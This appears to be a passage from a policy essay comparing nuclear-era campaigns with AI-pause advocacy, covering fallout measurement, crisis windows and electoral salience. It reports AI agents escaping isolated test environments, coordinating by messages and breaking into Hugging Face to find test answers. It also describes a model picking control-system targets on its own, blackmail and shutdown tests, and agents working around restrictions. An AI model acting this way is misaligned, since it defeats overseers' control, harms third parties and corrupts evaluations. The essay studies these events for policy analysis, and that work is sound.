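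The critics are right that a blackmail rate of 96 per cent in one fictional office doesn't show how often a model blackmails anyone in ordinary use. The defenders are also right that instructions in real workplaces are often as muddled as those in the shutdown test. As persuasion, though, the tests have the same problem Pauling had on television, because the public hears one expert give a frightening number and another explain why it means little.

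### Do the warnings move people?

There is little evidence on this. The best experimental evidence comes from three online studies with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. They showed people in the United States and Britain headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

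This is good news for a coalition that includes both camps, because it suggests that talk of extinction does not distract people from discrimination or lost jobs. But participants answered immediately after reading, so the studies do not show whether the worry lasted or led anyone to act.

AI campaigners have their equivalents of Schell and *The Day After*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, warns of human extinction as directly as Schell did, and *The AI Doc* reached cinemas in 2026. Neither has come close to the reach of *The Day After*, which most people watching television that night saw. A march on Washington named after the book had little more than 1,000 pledges at one point in 2026. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped after a real break-in and a researcher's resignation.

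### What an AI baby tooth would be

The tooth survey worked because strontium-90 had only one source and because teeth from before the heaviest testing still existed. Present harms from AI seldom have a single source or a clear baseline for comparison. Young people were unhappy before chatbots, for example, and companies cut jobs for many reasons. In one clear case of harm from a single system, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition error. San Francisco banned the technology in 2019, the year before his arrest, although Waging Nonviolence credits the arrest with forcing that ban and others. In 2024, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest people on a facial recognition match alone. Like the remedy for fallout, this one addressed the specific harm but did not limit AI development in general.

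A better candidate would be a harm that people already encounter and that resembles, on a small scale, the danger campaigners fear. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, sometimes do things that nobody authorised, such as deleting files or working around a restriction. Volunteers could donate records of their agents' work to an independent committee, which would count these actions for each generation of models. If 20,000 people each donated records of 50 tasks, the committee would have a million tasks to examine, and a rate of one unauthorised action per thousand tasks would produce 1,000 cases. The committee would have to publish the counts even if they fell with newer models.

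Such a project would need to start soon, as Reiss's did, because nobody can reconstruct the baseline once developers retire their older models and users delete the records. It would also need a committee that takes no position on a pause, and probably public money. The main obstacles are privacy, because the records contain people's work and correspondence, and the companies, which hold most of the data and could change what their products record.

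The way fallout science made a danger concrete carries over partly to AI. Scientists can make a danger concrete before it has killed anyone, and the campaign against nuclear testing succeeded without proving that fallout had made a single child ill. Staged tests and alarming films can bring people into the debate, but they rarely change opinions and can leave an audience feeling helpless. AI campaigners still lack a measurement from ordinary life that their opponents also accept. They should choose one carefully, because governments will probably fix only the problem it measures.

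## Crisis windows and AI warning shots

Louise Reiss's volunteers collected teeth for almost three years before she could publish a result. A shock can alert a government to a danger overnight, and many AI campaigners expect one to do more for a pause than years of measurement would. In nuclear history, some shocks led to treaties within months, others changed little, and several made governments build faster.

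### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known explanation in 1984. He argued that policymaking in Washington consists of three streams that usually run separately. In the problem stream, officials notice a few problems and ignore the rest. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups work on solutions, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes possible only when the three streams come together, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity.

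*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention moves on faster than anyone can write a law. The solution therefore has to exist before the shock. It also has to have been through "softening", in which other specialists criticise a proposal and trim it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to voters and legislators. Even a major event may not hold attention unless it confirms an existing worry. Politicians also tend to stay with a problem longer when they know a solution exists.

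The model is loose and hard to test, because a historian who knows that a law passed can nearly always find an earlier draft and say the proposal was ready before the shock. The best safeguard is to check which proposals existed before each shock, and to include shocks after which little changed.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the 1983 war scare

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nine months later their negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The solution was ready because the United States and Britain had presented two draft treaties in Geneva two months before the crisis, though the Soviet Union had rejected both. One banned all tests and relied on inspections inside the Soviet Union, while the other allowed underground tests and needed no inspectors.

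After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev tried again for the full ban but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. In July 1963 they settled for the partial one after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. They would quite possibly have reached it without the crisis, though later, because anger about fallout was already strong and both countries had just finished large series of tests. The crisis gave the two leaders a reason to hurry and to be seen making a deal, but it did not settle the inspection dispute that blocked the full ban.

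The 1983 war scare produced much less. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. A KGB officer who spied for Britain reported that Moscow had feared a real attack, although historians still dispute how serious the fear was.

Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, within weeks of Able Archer. He would probably have given some version of it anyway, because his advisers had been preparing a softer line for months and he faced an election that year. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in November, when the American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and stayed away until March 1985. Washington was readier to talk, but the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was dying. Campaigners could not use Able Archer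 because the public did not know about it.

### Two reactor accidents

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority over every American reactor, so it could act without waiting for Congress. It kept other reactors from the same manufacturer shut until their owners had made changes, and it issued no new operating licences until 1980. The industry set up its own inspection body before the end of 1979.

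The Three Mile Island accident had less effect on how many reactors the country built. Hultman and Koomey point out that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry was already struggling with costs and competition. Much of the decline that campaigners and their opponents both blame on the accident would therefore have happened anyway.

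Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the Three Mile Island accident with the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup law, and the new act passed 17 months later. The accident had less concrete results. Birkland contrasts the visible damage of the spill with the intangible effects of the accident. Kingdon's model suggests another reason for the difference, since Congress had been arguing over oil spill bills for years and could finish one.

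In Sweden, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to a referendum on nuclear power. The political scientist Nohrstedt tested whether politicians had learned something new about the risk or were protecting their parties, and found that short-term interests mattered more than learning. The opposition Social Democrats faced an election that September, and accepting a referendum about a week after the accident kept a divisive subject out of their campaign. A crisis can thus push politicians to act without changing their minds about the danger.

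Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, was a far worse accident, and governments responded to it quickly in some ways and slowly in others. By the end of September they had adopted a convention that obliges a country to report any nuclear accident whose radiation might cross a border. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had written guidelines on the subject the year before. Without Chernobyl the guidelines would probably have stayed voluntary.

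Closing reactors took much longer. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, but France kept building reactors. Chernobyl turned West Germany's Social Democrats against nuclear power within four months, and in August 1986 they resolved to end it within ten years. But they were in opposition until 1998, and the phase-out did not become law until 2002, 16 years after the resolution.

### Shocks that speeded up building

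The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller had wanted for years. In April 1950 officials gave Truman a plan for a huge military build-up, and he hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June. American defence spending more than tripled in three years. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The rocket alarmed Americans more than the satellite did, because a similar one could reach their cities. Congress paid for more missiles and created a space agency within a year, although the main missile programmes had already begun.

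The 1973 oil embargo was a Sputnik moment for nuclear power. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* compares the embargo with the two reactor accidents and finds that the embargo affected policy in Sweden, France and West Germany alike. France's state utility already wanted more reactors, and the government approved a crash programme within six months of the embargo.

In each of these cases, the shock came from a rival or a foreign supplier, and the solution already prepared was to build. After Chernobyl, people saw that a reactor in a friendly country could have the same effect as one in a hostile country, and after the missile crisis, both superpowers saw that they could destroy themselves. Whom people blame for a shock seems to matter about as much as how frightening it is. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and Cuba fits it only partly, because Soviet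 leaders, humiliated by having to withdraw their missiles, signed the test ban but also built a much larger arsenal.

### The argument over AI warning shots

People who hope that a limited AI disaster would bring controls expect the kind of sudden break Kingdon described. Phil Aroneanu, who directs Irreplaceable, thinks the "let it rip" position on AI will "break dramatically" once it breaks, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, told reporters that the alarming news of 2026 had given him hope that "we could actually survive this situation". Both men run campaigns that need supporters to believe such a break is possible, but the Chernobyl convention shows that it can happen.

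Eliezer Yudkowsky made the classic argument against waiting for a clearer sign in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). People who smell smoke often sit still because nobody else is moving, and an alarm makes it socially acceptable for everyone to leave at once. He expected that no event would do this for AI, and that people would therefore always find a reason to keep waiting.

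His colleague Nate Soares went further in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He pointed out that COVID-19 had given governments strong reason to ban laboratory experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which some scientists had long opposed, but they had not done so. The US government did suspend funding for the riskiest of these experiments in May 2025, under a new president. That weakens Soares' case a little, but a five-year delay would offer little reassurance about a technology that changes every few months.

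Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even a company that caught its own model trying to escape might well keep using it. He suggested that staff would attribute the attempt to a quirk of the model, and everyone would know that competitors were carrying on.

Some think the warnings have already come and gone. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay by digitalspirits, describes an attack on a water utility in which the intruders used Anthropic's model Claude. The security firm Dragos found that the intruders had not originally planned to attack the utility's physical equipment, but that Claude independently identified the control systems as a valuable target and worked out a way to reach them. The attack failed, and digitalspirits expressed surprise that people found the next incident surprising.

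An AI incident that leaves time to act will usually be small, and small incidents are easy to explain away. An incident that nobody could explain away might already have killed a great many people, so no decent campaign can plan on one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct answers and gained nothing by continuing.

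Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. In late May, one team at OpenAI had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand what that meant. On 3 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reports of such "red flags".

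OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world when it published its technical account on 26 August. Developers rarely describe their own failures in campaigners' language, and OpenAI's use of the phrase undercuts Yudkowsky's expectation that nobody would sound an alarm. But OpenAI drew a narrower lesson than campaigners did, promising better isolation and monitoring and saying it would pace its models' capabilities "when needed".

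Others explained the incident away. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported a divided reaction and noted that OpenAI had explicitly prompted the model to pursue advanced attacks. That prompt explains the hacking but not the target, since nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

The incident also supplied arguments for building more powerful AI. OpenAI argued that models with strong hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His own company had turned to a Chinese model to analyse the attack because safety restrictions prevented OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models from helping. Someone worried about China could conclude that American models had too many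 restrictions.

### Attention, company action and law

The table below shows what happened after the break-in. Each column lists an outcome that requires a different kind of decision, and a campaign can achieve one without making progress on the next.

| 2026 | Attention | Company action | Binding federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | PauseAI sign-ups double to about 100 a week | OpenAI quarantines the model mainly responsible | Two members of Congress introduce a shutdown bill |
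| August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | None |
| September | Coxon resigns; PauseAI gains 681 sign-ups in a week | Six technology chiefs sign a voluntary accord with Trump | Dozens of bills, no law |
| October and November | Student walkouts; hundreds march in London | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | Pause bills still in committee |

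Attention changed the most. Judging by the doubling, PauseAI was getting about 50 volunteers a week before the break-in, so the September figure was almost fourteen times as high. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week, and PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin, which probably drew some of the volunteers. Still, his warning seems to have led more people to volunteer than the break-in did.

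The two events probably worked together. Formosa Deportiva describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug, having never taken direct action, after a summer in which she heard about the break-in and then about Coxon. This fits Kingdon's point that an event holds attention when it confirms an existing worry. A campaign may need several shocks in a row. A single weekly peak is a poor guide to how many recruits will still be active in a year.

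The companies took real but limited action. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI says that it also delayed its largest kind of reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward, and tightened its safeguards. Some of this would have happened without the break-in, since OpenAI separately cites the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model as a reason for the new safeguards. Anthropic delayed pretraining for longer, but that delay followed so much other news that it is hard to attribute to the events of July. Both companies chose what to stop and when to start again.

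Shlegeris was therefore about half right. OpenAI stopped using the model that caused most of the trouble, but it soon went back to training others.

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on theirs. The next morning, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". PauseAI's best week for recruitment had come only days earlier, so attention peaked just as Congress ran out of time to legislate.

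Dozens of bills also suggest that no single solution was ready. Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill on the safety of advanced models in June, before the break-in. By December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, was rewriting their FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. Her version would require more incident reporting, along with audits of companies that use AI to build new models.

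House Democrats have asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* This is only a request, whereas five months after Chernobyl governments accepted a binding duty to report nuclear accidents. It also would not have exposed the July break-in much sooner, because OpenAI went public a day after identifying its agents as responsible. Most of the delay came between the first signs in May and the security alert on 19 July. A deadline that starts at detection does little if staff have detected signs of an incident but the company has not recognised them as one.

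A second shock that autumn shows what a quick binding response requires. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American officials believed a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Officials may have been drafting the rule already, which would fit Kingdon's model. The department had the legal power to act, several chip bills were in circulation, and the perceived threat came from a rival state. None of these conditions applied to the Hugging Face break-in. No agency could order OpenAI to stop training as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold a licence after Three Mile Island.

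Some opponents of AI development have gone to court instead. On 12 November Public Citizen, Irreplaceable's education fund and two other groups asked a California court to bar five developers from building or releasing anything more capable than their best current models. Athrappully (2026) reports that the groups cite the July break-in as part of their evidence. They accuse the companies of unfair competition under a state business law, an untested basis for freezing an industry. A ruling in their favor would be binding without a vote in Congress.

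After less than five months, it is too early to call the window wasted. The oil spill law took 17 months. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where they will hold 56 seats, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Supporters could avoid some of these obstacles by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill such as the annual defence act, where legislators are now trying to put the chip restrictions.

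Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes a detailed pause proposal, in bills introduced by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bills would halt work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. But the proposal has had little of the softening up that Kingdon thought necessary, and sponsors from both parties have backed milder ideas, such as requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. If another incident happened next spring, Congress would probably turn to those milder ideas.

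The lesson about crisis windows applies partly to AI. The incidents of 2026 raised alarm and led to short, voluntary pauses, but so far to no federal law that limits training. Campaigners cannot choose the next shock, but they can prepare a short bill that lets a named agency suspend training after an unauthorised break-in until outside investigators approve a restart. The new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to investigate such incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response, so it would be a sensible place to take a draft. The bill would need supporters who do not want a general pause, much as the 1963 treaty needed senators who wanted to go on testing underground. It would also have to be ready before an attack that Americans could blame on China, because most existing plans for that kind of shock are to build AI faster.

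## Electoral threat: public concern, salience and votes

A bill that is ready when a shock comes still needs legislators who are afraid to vote against it. They have reason to be afraid when enough people would change their vote over the issue, and most opinion polls don't measure how many would. Most Americans supported a nuclear freeze for years, but nuclear war was their leading worry only briefly.

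### Support and salience in the freeze years

Polls in 1982 and 1983 put support for a nuclear freeze by both superpowers above 70 per cent, but respondents only had to approve a proposal that pollsters read to them. Gallup measures salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup 2026). People answer in their own words, so they name an issue only if it is already on their minds.

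In December 1983, 24 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's main problem, more than named any other. According to The Nation, this was nearly four times the July share, which implies that 6 or 7 per cent named it in July. Even if all of them also wanted a freeze, only about one freeze supporter in ten considered nuclear war the main problem in July. The television film *The Day After* probably raised the December figure considerably.

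A surge in salience can fade. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fewer than 1 per cent did in August 2026. The freeze campaign had its best Gallup result eleven months before a presidential election, a long time for a television film to hold voters' attention.

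### The votes of 1982

A referendum avoids the problem of salience because it puts the question to every voter, including those who would never choose a senator based on it. This helps to explain why the freeze won in nine of ten states in the autumn of 1982, losing only in Arizona. In California it passed with about 52 per cent of the vote. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze, to the Senate over Governor Jerry Brown, who had campaigned on it.

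The Democrats gained 26 House seats in November 1982. Unemployment was above 10 per cent, the highest since the Second World War, so they would probably have gained seats without any peace movement.

Votes inside the House are better evidence of the campaign's influence. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. The following May it passed one by 278 to 149, a gain of 76 votes for the freeze side. The Democrats' net gain of 26 seats in the midterms cannot explain all of it. Some of the rest came from heavy amendments that softened the resolution. But many returning members had also just seen the freeze win in their own states, and voting for a non-binding resolution was an easy way to respond. The Senate, where only a third of the seats had been up for election, blocked it.

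### How 1984 made the freeze a party issue

Every major candidate for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination endorsed a nuclear freeze. Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, then won 49 states, which made it look as though voters had rejected the freeze itself.

Reagan won about 59 per cent of the popular vote in 1984. If 70 per cent of voters still wanted a freeze, then at least 29 per cent of voters, about half of Reagan's supporters, wanted a freeze and voted for him anyway (59 + 70 − 100). The economy was growing fast, and Reagan had softened his language about the Soviet Union since January, so a voter who cared about both prosperity and peace had little reason to vote against him.

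Becoming a partisan issue hurt the nuclear freeze. In 1980 it had won in districts that Reagan carried, but by 1984 a Republican who supported it was siding with the Democratic presidential candidate. A partisan issue threatens politicians much less, because one party takes its supporters for granted and the other assumes it cannot win them. Randy Kehler, who had put the first freeze question on the ballot, regretted allying with politicians who he thought had signed on only because they disliked Reagan.

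### Why the White House worried anyway

Reagan's staff took the movement seriously well before Gallup's figures gave them much reason to. William Clark called the freeze a major challenge in an April 1982 memo, more than a year before the July 1983 poll in which only 6 or 7 per cent named nuclear war. The Nation reports that Reagan's communications director described a widespread view in the administration that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the ...". Later in 1982 Reagan began calling the movement a Soviet plot, although the FBI and the CIA found no evidence of this.

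The communications director was describing a danger to weapons programmes, which Congress could refuse to fund, rather than to Reagan's re-election. Members of the House faced voters every two years and had to defend each vote on the MX missile. So the electoral threat affected the president mostly through legislators, who had more to fear from voters than he did.

Officials also couldn't know in 1982 how few votes the freeze would move. That uncertainty helped the campaign, but it ended with Reagan's landslide in 1984. A movement may be better off if its electoral threat is never tested than if it is tested and publicly fails.

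### What Americans say about AI

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The first figure is close to the 70 per cent support for the nuclear freeze, but it is easier to agree that AI is moving too fast than to support a freeze, because someone can hold that view and want only better rules or a little more time.

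About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most gave high ratings to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Gallup's open question does make people choose, and few name AI. The monthly table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* runs to September 2026 and has no separate line for AI. The nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1 per cent. This probably understates concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it may answer "jobs" or "the economy". But even several times that share would be well below the 24 per cent who named nuclear war in December 1983.

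Other evidence points to higher salience. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI is a bigger issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Both results can be true, because AI could rank above those three issues and still far below prices. Few people name any of the three in answer to Gallup's question either.

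Congressional staff had a similar impression in the spring. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior aides which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Some 93 per cent named inflation and 6 per cent named AI or data centres, with hardly any difference between the parties. The survey came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so aides may have changed their minds since.

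An April poll suggests one reason why voters' dislike of AI has so little effect on how they vote. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that 54 per cent of voters had an unfavourable view of AI, but 43 per cent said it made no difference to their own lives. People are less likely to vote on a technology they dislike but hardly notice than on the price of petrol.

### What the exit polls measured

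Two-thirds of voters in the 3 November 2026 election said AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit (2026). NBC's question about voters' priorities could not measure the salience of AI because AI was not among its six choices, which are listed in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The economy came first with 39 per cent, followed by the state of democracy with 33 and immigration with 14.

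The figure most favourable to campaigners comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. However, the question was about data centres, which people can oppose because of noise, water or electricity prices without any view on AI models. Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. Roughly nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), so data centres were a secondary issue by comparison.

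The CBS results include a more direct test of whether opinion moved votes. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Like Reagan's pro-freeze voters in 1984, many of them stayed with their party despite disagreeing with it.

### Extinction, jobs or electricity bills

Fear of losing control of AI explains only some of the public concern about it, though campaigners for a pause would like it to explain all of it. In AP-NORC's poll, keeping AI under human control was as common a priority as protecting workers, which would have been surprising a few years ago. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

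People worry more about present harms, though. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In the Fox poll, voters thought by 63 per cent to 13 that AI harmed privacy, and by 56 to 21 that it harmed job creation. Opposition to data centres is strongest of all. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, and 48 per cent of all Americans were strongly opposed.

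One person can hold several of these fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the AP, was most worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said he had no control over what happened. A politician could win his vote with a law protecting truck drivers, without restricting the training of new models.

The nuclear freeze campaign had less trouble turning public concern into electoral pressure. People who feared nuclear war had one obvious demand, and they could see from the vote on the freeze resolution which representatives had listened. People who fear AI might ask for many different policies, and a legislator can look responsive by supporting only one or two.

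### The super PAC contest

Campaign spending gave politicians a second reason to think about AI in 2026. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Money from the AI industry funds both, and neither campaigned for a pause. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two camps, and NDTV Profit gives their totals.

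| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors; Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races undecided |
| Primary campaign of Alex Bores | About $15 million for him | About $8 million against him |

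Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The two networks' biggest fight was over Bores's Democratic primary in New York in June, on which they spent more than 40 per cent of their primary money. Bores had helped write the state's law on advanced AI models.

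Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and none, and the result does not prove that the industry can punish a regulator. The victory also caused problems for the industry. After the primary, Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million when OpenAI employees objected, and in October Sam Altman, who runs the company, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

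Leading the Future's allies did worse in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. They spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, by Stan's count. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brad Carson of Public First concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". Andrews also promised phone-free schools and stronger online protection for children, so it's hard to say how much the nickname contributed to her win.

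Industry money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another main beneficiary, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Candidates who take the industry's money and still say such things evidently think voters matter more than donors on this subject.

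### A wave with many causes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in 2026, and Republicans would have done badly even if AI had not been an issue. In the NBC exit poll, 63 per cent of voters disapproved of Trump and 75 per cent thought the economy was in poor shape. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that voters blamed Trump for inflation because of his tariffs and his war with Iran. In the AP's survey of about 80,000 voters, roughly four in ten wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to him (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

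A wave like this makes nearly every Democratic theme look successful. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both attacked data centres and won, but Democrats also won in unlikely places on other themes. The wave also distorts the records of the super PACs, because most Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side favoured by cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans, and much of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry.

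A better test would compare similar districts. Suppose Democrats who campaigned against AI companies improved on their party's 2024 result by nine points, while Democrats in comparable districts who hardly mentioned AI improved by eight. The wave would explain eight points and the AI message at most one. A one-point gain would decide few elections, but it could decide control of a closely divided chamber. Even this comparison could mislead, because candidates tend to choose themes that suit their districts.

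For now, politicians will act on impressions, and those impressions favour regulation. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. He has an interest in saying so. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, has less, and she told Miller and colleagues that her party's talk of beating China "did not resonate at all" where it was most needed. Reagan's officials overestimated the freeze's electoral power but still changed their behaviour, so an exaggerated belief about the electoral threat in 2026 could still help campaigners.

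However, the belief is not tied to a pause. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that the progressive group Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. A candidate could meet that demand by supporting safety tests or incident reports.

### Keeping Republicans in

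AI is less partisan today than the freeze was in 1984, but it is becoming more so. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Few people thought either party handled the issue better. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives and sponsors a bill to pause advanced AI, called the midterms an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake and told the new Democratic majority to make the issue a top priority. If Democrats treat AI safety as their own victory, Republican voters who share the worry may come to see it as an attack on Trump.

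Democrats can't pass much alone, because most bills will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate. The wave has also removed some of the Republicans whom Public First supported. Others remain, such as Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Kehler's regret about 1984 is a good argument for featuring such Republicans prominently in the campaign, even if that means a milder tone about Trump.

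### Two years is a long time

In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe, and the first arrived in late 1983. Two national elections fell in between, and a movement that barely existed at the start had time to win referendums, lobby Congress and affect the negotiations. The weapons took years to build, so voters had a chance to object before governments deployed them.

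AI developers move much faster than this. Each leading company can train and release several models before the next federal election, in November 2028. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 9,000 chips today will need about 1,000 by then. An electoral threat that develops only in 2028 would come too late to stop AI systems built in 2027.

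Reagan faced re-election in 1984, which gave him a reason to look peaceful. The Constitution bars Trump from another term, so voters can punish only his party and whoever hopes to succeed him.

Elections influence politicians before they happen. Presidential candidates will start competing for support in 2027, and members of the new House will face voters again in 2028. Casar's allies could use their majority to force an early vote on a pause, as freeze supporters did in 1982, when they lost by two votes. Even a lost vote would record each member's position, which polls about AI's pace cannot do. Campaigners could also put an advisory question about a mutual halt on state ballots in 2028, including in some states Trump won, so that people who care mostly about prices would still be asked about it.

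Until something like that happens, the electoral threat only partly carries over to AI. Voters have made politicians wary of appearing to serve AI companies, which should help to pass modest rules and block data centres. But this gives legislators little reason to vote for a pause, because hardly anyone has yet lost a seat for opposing one and few people still rank AI above the cost of living. The freeze campaign had wide support, a clear vote to watch and a president who wanted a second term, yet it influenced Congress more than it influenced how people voted.

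## Allies inside government and inside the laboratories

The freeze campaign worried Congress, but presidents and their officials negotiate treaties. In the 1960s and again in the 1980s, some of those officials wanted arms control before protesters demanded it. Outside pressure can help these officials by giving them a reason to raise the subject and political cover, since they can tell colleagues that voters or foreign governments expect an answer. They can then draft a proposal and defend it in meetings that no campaigner attends. How much credit the movement deserves depends on what these officials would have done without it.

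### The editor and the science adviser

Late in 1962, Pope John XXIII asked Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review* and a co-founder of SANE, to meet Nikita Khrushchev about the Vatican's relations with the Kremlin. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Cousins first went to see President Kennedy and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the United States wanted peaceful relations and a test ban.

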